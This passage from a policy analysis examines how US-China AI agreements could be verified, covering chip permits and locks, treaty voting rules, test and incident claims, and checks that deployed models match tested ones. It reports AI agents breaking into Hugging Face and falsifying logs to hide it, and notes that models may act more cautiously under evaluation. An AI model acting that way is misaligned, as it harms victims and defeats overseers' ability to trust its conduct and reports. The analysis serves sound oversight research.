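Permits would have to expire within seven hours to keep the 100,000-chip site from reaching 10²⁴ FLOP. A 30-day permit would allow about 10²⁶. Short permits limit the damage from a refusal, but they also mean that a lost connection or an office dispute can shut a site down. Letting chips run slowly after a permit expires would reduce that disruption. Inspectors could also give small sites longer permits, since a site with 1,000 chips would need about 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

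The lock might not hold, because the host has the chips and may employ excellent engineers. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, and Baker and colleagues add that a supplier might build in a weakness. One response is to put each chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of such a device in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

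Inspectors could also guard the enclosures, but that protection would end if the host expelled them, which is when the permits have to work. No inspectors would then be there to stop people from tampering with the chips. Even so, if a forbidden run took days, a lock that took months to defeat would be valuable because it would give other governments time to negotiate.

An attacker who blocked the permits could use the same lock to shut down every service that depended on the chips. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with verification tools that double as enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would prevent one hostile government from switching off another's chips, but it would also let a violator's ally prevent a shutdown.

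Scher and colleagues mention a licence with the opposite default, under which several parties must approve continued operation. If approval must be unanimous, any one party can stop everyone else's chips. With five approving parties and a rule that any three can renew the licence, no single party could stop the chips through absence or malice. Two governments acting alone can require only one approval or both, so they would need outsiders as additional approvers to use a rule like this.

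Governments may also refuse to depend on a rival for permission to run their computers. Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's clusters, so that both countries were exposed. But if one economy relied less on AI, that country would have less to lose, much as Russia had an advantage over Ukraine in the Istanbul grain centre. Scher and colleagues also mention putting important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a party withdrew. Governments would then depend on the host countries instead.

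The millions of chips already in use have no such lock. Scher and colleagues think engineers could retrofit them in one to two years if inspectors were already tracking them. Baker and colleagues warn that some insecure chips may need replacing, although external devices could make others verifiable. Owners usually replace AI chips after a few years, so a rule for new chips would gradually cover most of the world's capacity. Until then, anyone planning to cheat would have a reason to keep old chips, and more efficient training methods would make those chips more useful.

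### What the draft treaty does about refusal

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues relies on a simpler rule than permits, with a similar purpose. If the treaty's technical body cannot get enough assurance about how a site is using its chips, the host must switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. The treaty also lists remote deactivation among the methods inspectors may use. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as the reliable fallback for monitored sites, but it is reliable only while the host obeys, because the host controls the electricity.

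The draft's voting rules are weaker than its technical rules. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus, and either country could veto a decision by the technical body. A challenge inspection would also need consensus. The draft does not bar council members from voting on inspections of their own territory, so either country could block a visit to a suspected site at home. The two could still order an inspection in another country, which would have no vote.

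The draft's challenge inspections are modeled on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives the accused no vote and lets an inspection go ahead unless the council stops it. The draft reverses both rules. Scher and colleagues defend giving the two powers control by arguing that no agreement would work without them. That is probably true, but their consensus rule would fail if one power accused the other, which is the dispute most likely to threaten the agreement.

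Once the council approved an inspection, the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site, which chemical inspectors are not fully allowed to do. The host could still cause delay by objecting to proposed inspectors, because both it and the requesting country would have to approve them. The body would keep lists of approved inspectors to reduce that risk. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changed the number.

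If a member left its seat empty, the council could not reach consensus, so it could not approve a challenge inspection or adopt a budget. If the head of the technical body lowered a training limit in an emergency, the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council confirmed it. But declared training runs above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. If either country recalled its inspectors, such runs would have to stop everywhere, including in that country. This would discourage a government that wanted to keep training from recalling them, but it would also let a government that cared less about training hold up everyone else's runs.

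The draft allows governments to act alone when the council cannot settle a dispute. Each may use its satellites and spies, and the technical body must give the United States and China all the information it holds. A party with credible evidence of forbidden development may impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the data centre. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 attacks on Iran as precedents. In both countries, the bombing led to inspectors losing access. An attack on a data centre would stop the computation there, but inspectors would then have to find out whether the host had already copied the model elsewhere.

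## Whether such a body could monitor AI safety commitments

Limits on chips and training runs restrict how much a developer can compute. A safety commitment is a promise about conduct, such as how a developer tests and secures a model or whom it tells when something goes wrong. Two inspectors counting the chips in a data center should get the same number, but they could read the same records and disagree about whether the developer tests its models adequately.

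A promise to secure a model is hard to check because a thief who copies the weights leaves the original file in place. Inspectors can examine locks, passwords and staff vetting, but a clean record may only mean that nobody noticed a theft. A promise to control a model is hard to check because engineers can change a safety filter in minutes, so an accurate inspection report may be out of date within a day.

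Checking can also do harm. An evaluator who confirms that a model can help design a pathogen has to see the answers. If the developer learns the questions beforehand, it can train the model to pass.

### Turning promises into claims

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, 2026) examines how to turn the aims of AI governance into "concrete, checkable claims". Such a claim must specify which system it covers, what someone did, when they did it and what would prove it. The table sets out these details for three commitments, using example deadlines.

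| Commitment | Claim that inspectors could check | Evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | Evaluators ran an agreed set of tests on this exact model at least 30 days before release, and it scored below the agreed danger level | The model's fingerprint, the questions, the full answers, release records | Developer and evaluator |
| Report incidents | The government alerted its counterpart within 24 hours of learning that an AI system had broken into computers in the other country | Security logs, time of discovery, a copy of the alert | Developer, cloud provider, victim and both governments |
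| Keep humans in charge of military decisions | A named officer approved each strike before launch, and the weapon could not fire without that approval | Command logs, software designs, orders, records of exercises | The armed forces |

The testing claim is narrower than the promise behind it. A good result shows that the model did nothing dangerous under those conditions, but a user with better prompts or tools might still get dangerous help from it. Luck matters as well. If a model gives dangerous help in none of 300 independent attempts, a common rule of thumb for 95 per cent confidence puts an upper limit on the true rate:

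*highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of attempts without a failure*

The limit here is 1 per cent, a rate at which 100,000 similar attempts by users would produce 1,000 dangerous answers. An agreement would therefore have to fix how many attempts the testers make, which tools they may use and what score stops a release.

Incident reports are easier to check when the harm crosses a border, because the victim has evidence too. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. A 24-hour deadline running from the developer's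 discovery would have started four days after the victim went public. A deadline running from the first suspicious sign would bring earlier warnings but more false alarms. Developers would also have to store a copy of the logs where their agents could not alter it.

Inspectors could estimate how many incidents a developer leaves out by comparing its reports with an independent list compiled from victims and security firms:

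*estimated total = incidents reported × incidents found independently ÷ incidents on both lists*

Suppose a developer reports 20 incidents, outsiders find 15, and 5 appear on both lists. The developer reported a third of the incidents that outsiders found, so if its 20 reports are also about a third of all incidents, the total is about 60. This estimate assumes that the two lists are independent. But a spectacular incident is likely to appear on both lists and a minor one on neither, so the true total would probably be higher. A near miss inside a laboratory might have no outside witness.

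The military claim is the hardest to check, because one side holds all the evidence and has strong reasons to keep it secret. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but they cannot show whether a person or a program chose the target. An army could demonstrate a weapon that needs an officer's approval to fire, much as the United States demonstrated its converted bombers to Russia. Unlike the bomber conversions, that approval requirement could be removed by a software update the next day.

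Even genuine approval may mean little. If ten officers approve 600 targets in an hour, each has one minute per target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warns in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. Officers can also act on false information from a machine. According to the national security website War on the Rocks (2026), Washington and Beijing came close to war in the spring of 2026 because of an intelligence report that AI had produced and that was false. A rule requiring human approval would not have prevented that kind of mistake, because a person could have approved an attack based on the report.

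### Checking that the tested model is the one in use

A company could give evaluators a cautious model, then release a more capable one under the same name. To rule this out, an outsider has to establish which file of weights was tested and confirm that the servers answering users run that same file.

The evaluator first fingerprints the weights, using the same kind of hash that a network tap uses. The evaluator then has to load that same file and run the tests, or watch someone else do it. If the company runs the tests alone and sends only the results, it could test a different model from the fingerprinted one.

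When the model is released, the servers running it have to show the same fingerprint. Some chips can record which software and data they load and sign the record with a key built into the hardware, a process called remote attestation. The outsider checks the signature without seeing the weights. This works only if the company cannot extract the key or tamper with the chip, and if every server takes part. Otherwise, the company could attest to one server with the matching fingerprint and serve most users from others running a different model.

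An outside evaluator could also keep a copy of the tested model in a secure facility, send the same questions to that copy and to the public service, and compare the answers. If the evaluator switches off the random choices that models normally make when they write, the answers should match apart from small differences caused by how different chips round numbers. If the company secretly sends one request in 1,000 to another model, 3,000 comparisons have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those requests.

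If a company answers some requests with a model other than the one tested, an evaluator can detect this only if the answers differ noticeably. The company must also be unable to recognise the evaluator's questions, or it could send them all to the tested model. Evaluators could use ordinary accounts, or rerun past requests chosen at random from the company's records. The second method is harder for the company to evade but exposes what real users asked.

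A matching fingerprint identifies only the weights. The same model is more dangerous with internet access and no safety filter than in a plain chat window, so the evaluator also has to record the instructions, filters and tools. Companies also change the weights for innocent reasons. They compress models to make them cheaper to run and retrain them to fix faults, and either step produces a new fingerprint. Requiring a full test after every change would discourage repairs, so an agreement could require one only after substantial retraining or the addition of new tools, and a short test after minor changes.

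These checks establish which model the company tested, but not whether it behaves the same way outside the test. A model may act more cautiously if the questions reveal that it is being evaluated. Comparisons with the public service also reveal nothing about a stronger model that the company uses only internally. To find such a model, inspectors would need the same kind of chip-time records that could reveal a hidden training run.

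### Three approaches to verification

Shih and colleagues discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They treat these approaches as complementary and say that the mechanisms differ in maturity. Judging by the names, oversight relies on people who examine a developer's work, proof on mathematical evidence that the developer supplies, and infrastructure on the chips, networks and buildings where the model runs.

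Oversight needs the most continuous cooperation. To confirm a test before release, a foreign evaluator would need a visa, a desk, access to the model and staff who answer questions. A government or company could withhold any of these, as Iraq and Iran did with weapons inspectors. The advantage of oversight is that an evaluator in the building may hear about a skipped test that does not appear in any record. A refusal to cooperate is also immediately obvious.

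A developer can prove some claims about a model without revealing its secrets. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, shows mathematically that a hidden model produced a stated score on a given test. For large models, such proofs still take far more computation than the test itself. Only the developer can produce them, so they also depend on its cooperation. If it stops cooperating, outsiders keep the old proofs and fingerprints but learn nothing about the next model. A valid proof also does not show whether the test was any good or whether the company has another, undeclared model.

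Monitoring infrastructure needs the host's cooperation mainly at the start, when the host must either let someone install the devices or buy chips with the right features. The devices could then keep recording which model runs on which machines, though the host could still disconnect them. This approach suits claims about a model's identity, but it cannot show that a government passed on a warning. No army is likely to accept a rival's recording devices in its command posts.

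If one party stopped cooperating after monitoring devices were installed, the devices would probably preserve more evidence than any other method. If it had refused to cooperate from the start, there would be no devices, proofs or resident evaluators. The other party could only test public products, question victims and rely on its own intelligence gathering. Those sources might show that a released model lacks a promised safeguard, but they would rarely show who approves military strikes.

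### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI safety. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, these talks were among the main results of a summit in Beijing in May 2026, but disputes about intent, access, verification and security could easily disrupt them. The two governments had already held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

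Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set up the new dialogue under the existing trade mechanism and held its first session, on the risks and benefits of AI, according to *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The report cites the Chinese commerce ministry's account of trade consultations in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September.

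Trump and Xi confirmed the arrangement at their Washington summit later that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical texts. Both governments announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The White House called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, and said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text calls it AI.

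Both governments expected another session in November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that they had settled on the 27th. This appears to be the only report of the date, and it is unclear whether the session took place. In a column for the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri still described it as planned for that month and suggested that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

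The incident channel had not visibly advanced beyond a plan. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish it, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that no public statement specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) had raised the more basic problem that nobody had said what kind of incident would count.

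In VOA's report on the channel, the technology policy consultant Paul Triolo proposes an alert whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold is easier to check, because investigators can establish a break-in without first assessing the damage, but it would produce many more alerts.

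Some Chinese participants seem to want more than a telephone line. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, draws on conversations with people involved in the Chinese negotiations. It lists three subjects for the November talks: a common grading of risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider framework that includes other countries. The reporting rules would cover which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a side that fails to report. A rule on failure to report would take the channel closest to verification, because somebody would have to decide that a report was missing. Neither government has announced such a rule.

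Bessent had more modest hopes for the dialogue, expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This would help each government judge the other's claims, but it would not oblige either to test a particular model or show anyone the results. War on the Rocks notes that neither the dialogue nor the channel has a verification or enforcement mechanism, and classes both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding.

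Channels for voluntary alerts can still be useful. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In October 2016 President Barack Obama used it to warn Russia about interference in the American election. A warning of this kind needs no inspector, because the sender wants the recipient to know. But a government may want to hide an accident in one of its own laboratories, so a channel that relies on voluntary alerts will work worst for the incidents the other side most needs to hear about.

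### The understanding on human control

Trump and Xi reached an understanding on military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Bessent. He told CNBC the next day that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, which would cover a drone's choice of a single target. In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). One general might satisfy that version by approving a campaign and leaving every later choice to software.

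VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The joint nuclear declaration issued in Shenzhen the same day, by contrast, was available for outsiders to read. China's foreign ministry said that both countries should keep AI under human control but did not mention specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

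An earlier promise was narrower and better documented, though it also had no verification. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, as Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports. Each government has good reasons of its own to keep that promise. The Shenzhen understanding is more tempting to break because it covers weapons for which speed may bring an advantage.

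### When one side stopped answering

US–China channels have broken down before, usually because of disputes that their staff could not settle. The oldest military channel is the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers from the two countries meet to prevent dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. In December 2020 the US Indo-Pacific Command announced that China had failed to appear for a scheduled online meeting, and cited this as evidence that China did not honour its agreements. China's navy replied that the Americans had insisted on their own topics and tried to force China to attend before the two sides had agreed on an agenda. Neither government denied that the meeting had been missed, but they disagreed about whether China had been obliged to attend, and the agreement gave nobody the authority to decide.

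In August 2022, China suspended a hotline with the United States because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. China also cancelled that year's maritime safety talks. It said the visit had violated its sovereignty, while Washington said the trip was consistent with its long-standing policy and that China was overreacting. The governments agreed to reopen the line in November 2023, but made little use of it afterwards.

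China's foreign ministry also cited American arms sales to Taiwan when it declared nuclear talks suspended in July 2024. The US State Department accused China of following Russia's example by refusing to discuss arms control while the United States and China had other disputes. China's position has some logic, since a government may not want to discuss its arsenal with a country that is arming its opponent. But both the 2022 and 2024 suspensions removed contact when relations were bad, which is when a channel for preventing accidents is most useful.

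Contacts have since recovered. The maritime group met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times (2026). The officers agreed in Shanghai on the topics for their 2027 working group meeting, which should make a quarrel like the one in 2020 less likely. The two defence ministries discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. They have also been working on a memorandum about accident prevention, but disagreement among American officials has slowed progress, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

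*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the American research institute IAPS, proposes an AI body based on the maritime agreement. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. After an incident, the two sides would consult and review what had happened. Through the technical subgroups, engineers in each country would already know a counterpart they could call. But a meeting under the maritime agreement was missed in 2020 and another was cancelled in 2022, and a body with the same structure would have the same weakness.

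The present dialogue is also weakened by being part of the trade talks. Bessent negotiates over tariffs with the same Chinese official who leads the AI dialogue. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. The meeting went ahead, so a new restriction does not automatically end contact. But if China did retaliate, it could cancel a session or leave an alert unanswered without harming its own AI industry.

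A routine exchange of test messages would at least show whether the line worked. If each side had to reply to a daily message within an hour, a missed reply would be obvious immediately, and neither side would reveal any secrets. A government would then find out before an emergency if nobody was on duty, though the test would not prove that the staff would pass on bad news.

### When a company declines

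Governments depend on companies for most of their evidence about tests and incidents. Triolo points out that the United States and China would each need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents before they could reliably warn each other. Without such rules, a government acting in good faith could fail to send an alert because the company had never reported the incident.

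The main American arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* describes a system of internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. He called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is legally unenforceable. If a company refuses to show its auditor a model, the auditor can object or resign and the government can criticise the company in public, but the accord itself gives neither a way to compel access.

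An outside auditor may still find problems that a company has missed, and a public resignation would embarrass a firm seeking customers or investors. But the company chooses how much the auditor sees. Trump also has little wish to compel companies. In Shenzhen he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA.

Embedded evaluators could see more than a visiting auditor. In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting third-party evaluators who work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Evaluators present during development could take a model's fingerprint before release, watch the tests and notice late changes, which would solve much of the problem of confirming that the deployed model is the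 one that was tested.

Like resident inspectors whose host can expel them, the evaluators would have no right under the pledge to stay if Anthropic or OpenAI withdrew the invitation. A contract could reduce the risk by letting them announce publicly that they had lost access and name the model they had been examining. The company could not then present an unfinished evaluation as a completed one, though it could still release the model.

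The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further. It lets the European Commission demand information from companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU. If the information is insufficient, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents.

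A company that refuses access or supplies incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit would be €1.5 billion. The Commission can also request that a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and fine it if it does not comply.

The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026, so there is little evidence of how well they work. A rich company might prefer a fine to disclosing a dangerous flaw, or challenge the decision in court while continuing to sell the model. It could also withdraw the model from Europe, which would protect European customers but leave the Commission with little influence over its use elsewhere. Even so, a company that refuses to cooperate risks a fine under European law, but only damage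 to its reputation under the American accord.

These powers work because the Commission regulates companies that want to sell in the EU. Washington and Beijing would not give a joint body similar authority over their armed forces, and the EU has not claimed it over its members' forces. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Commission could not use the Act to find out whether an officer had approved a strike.
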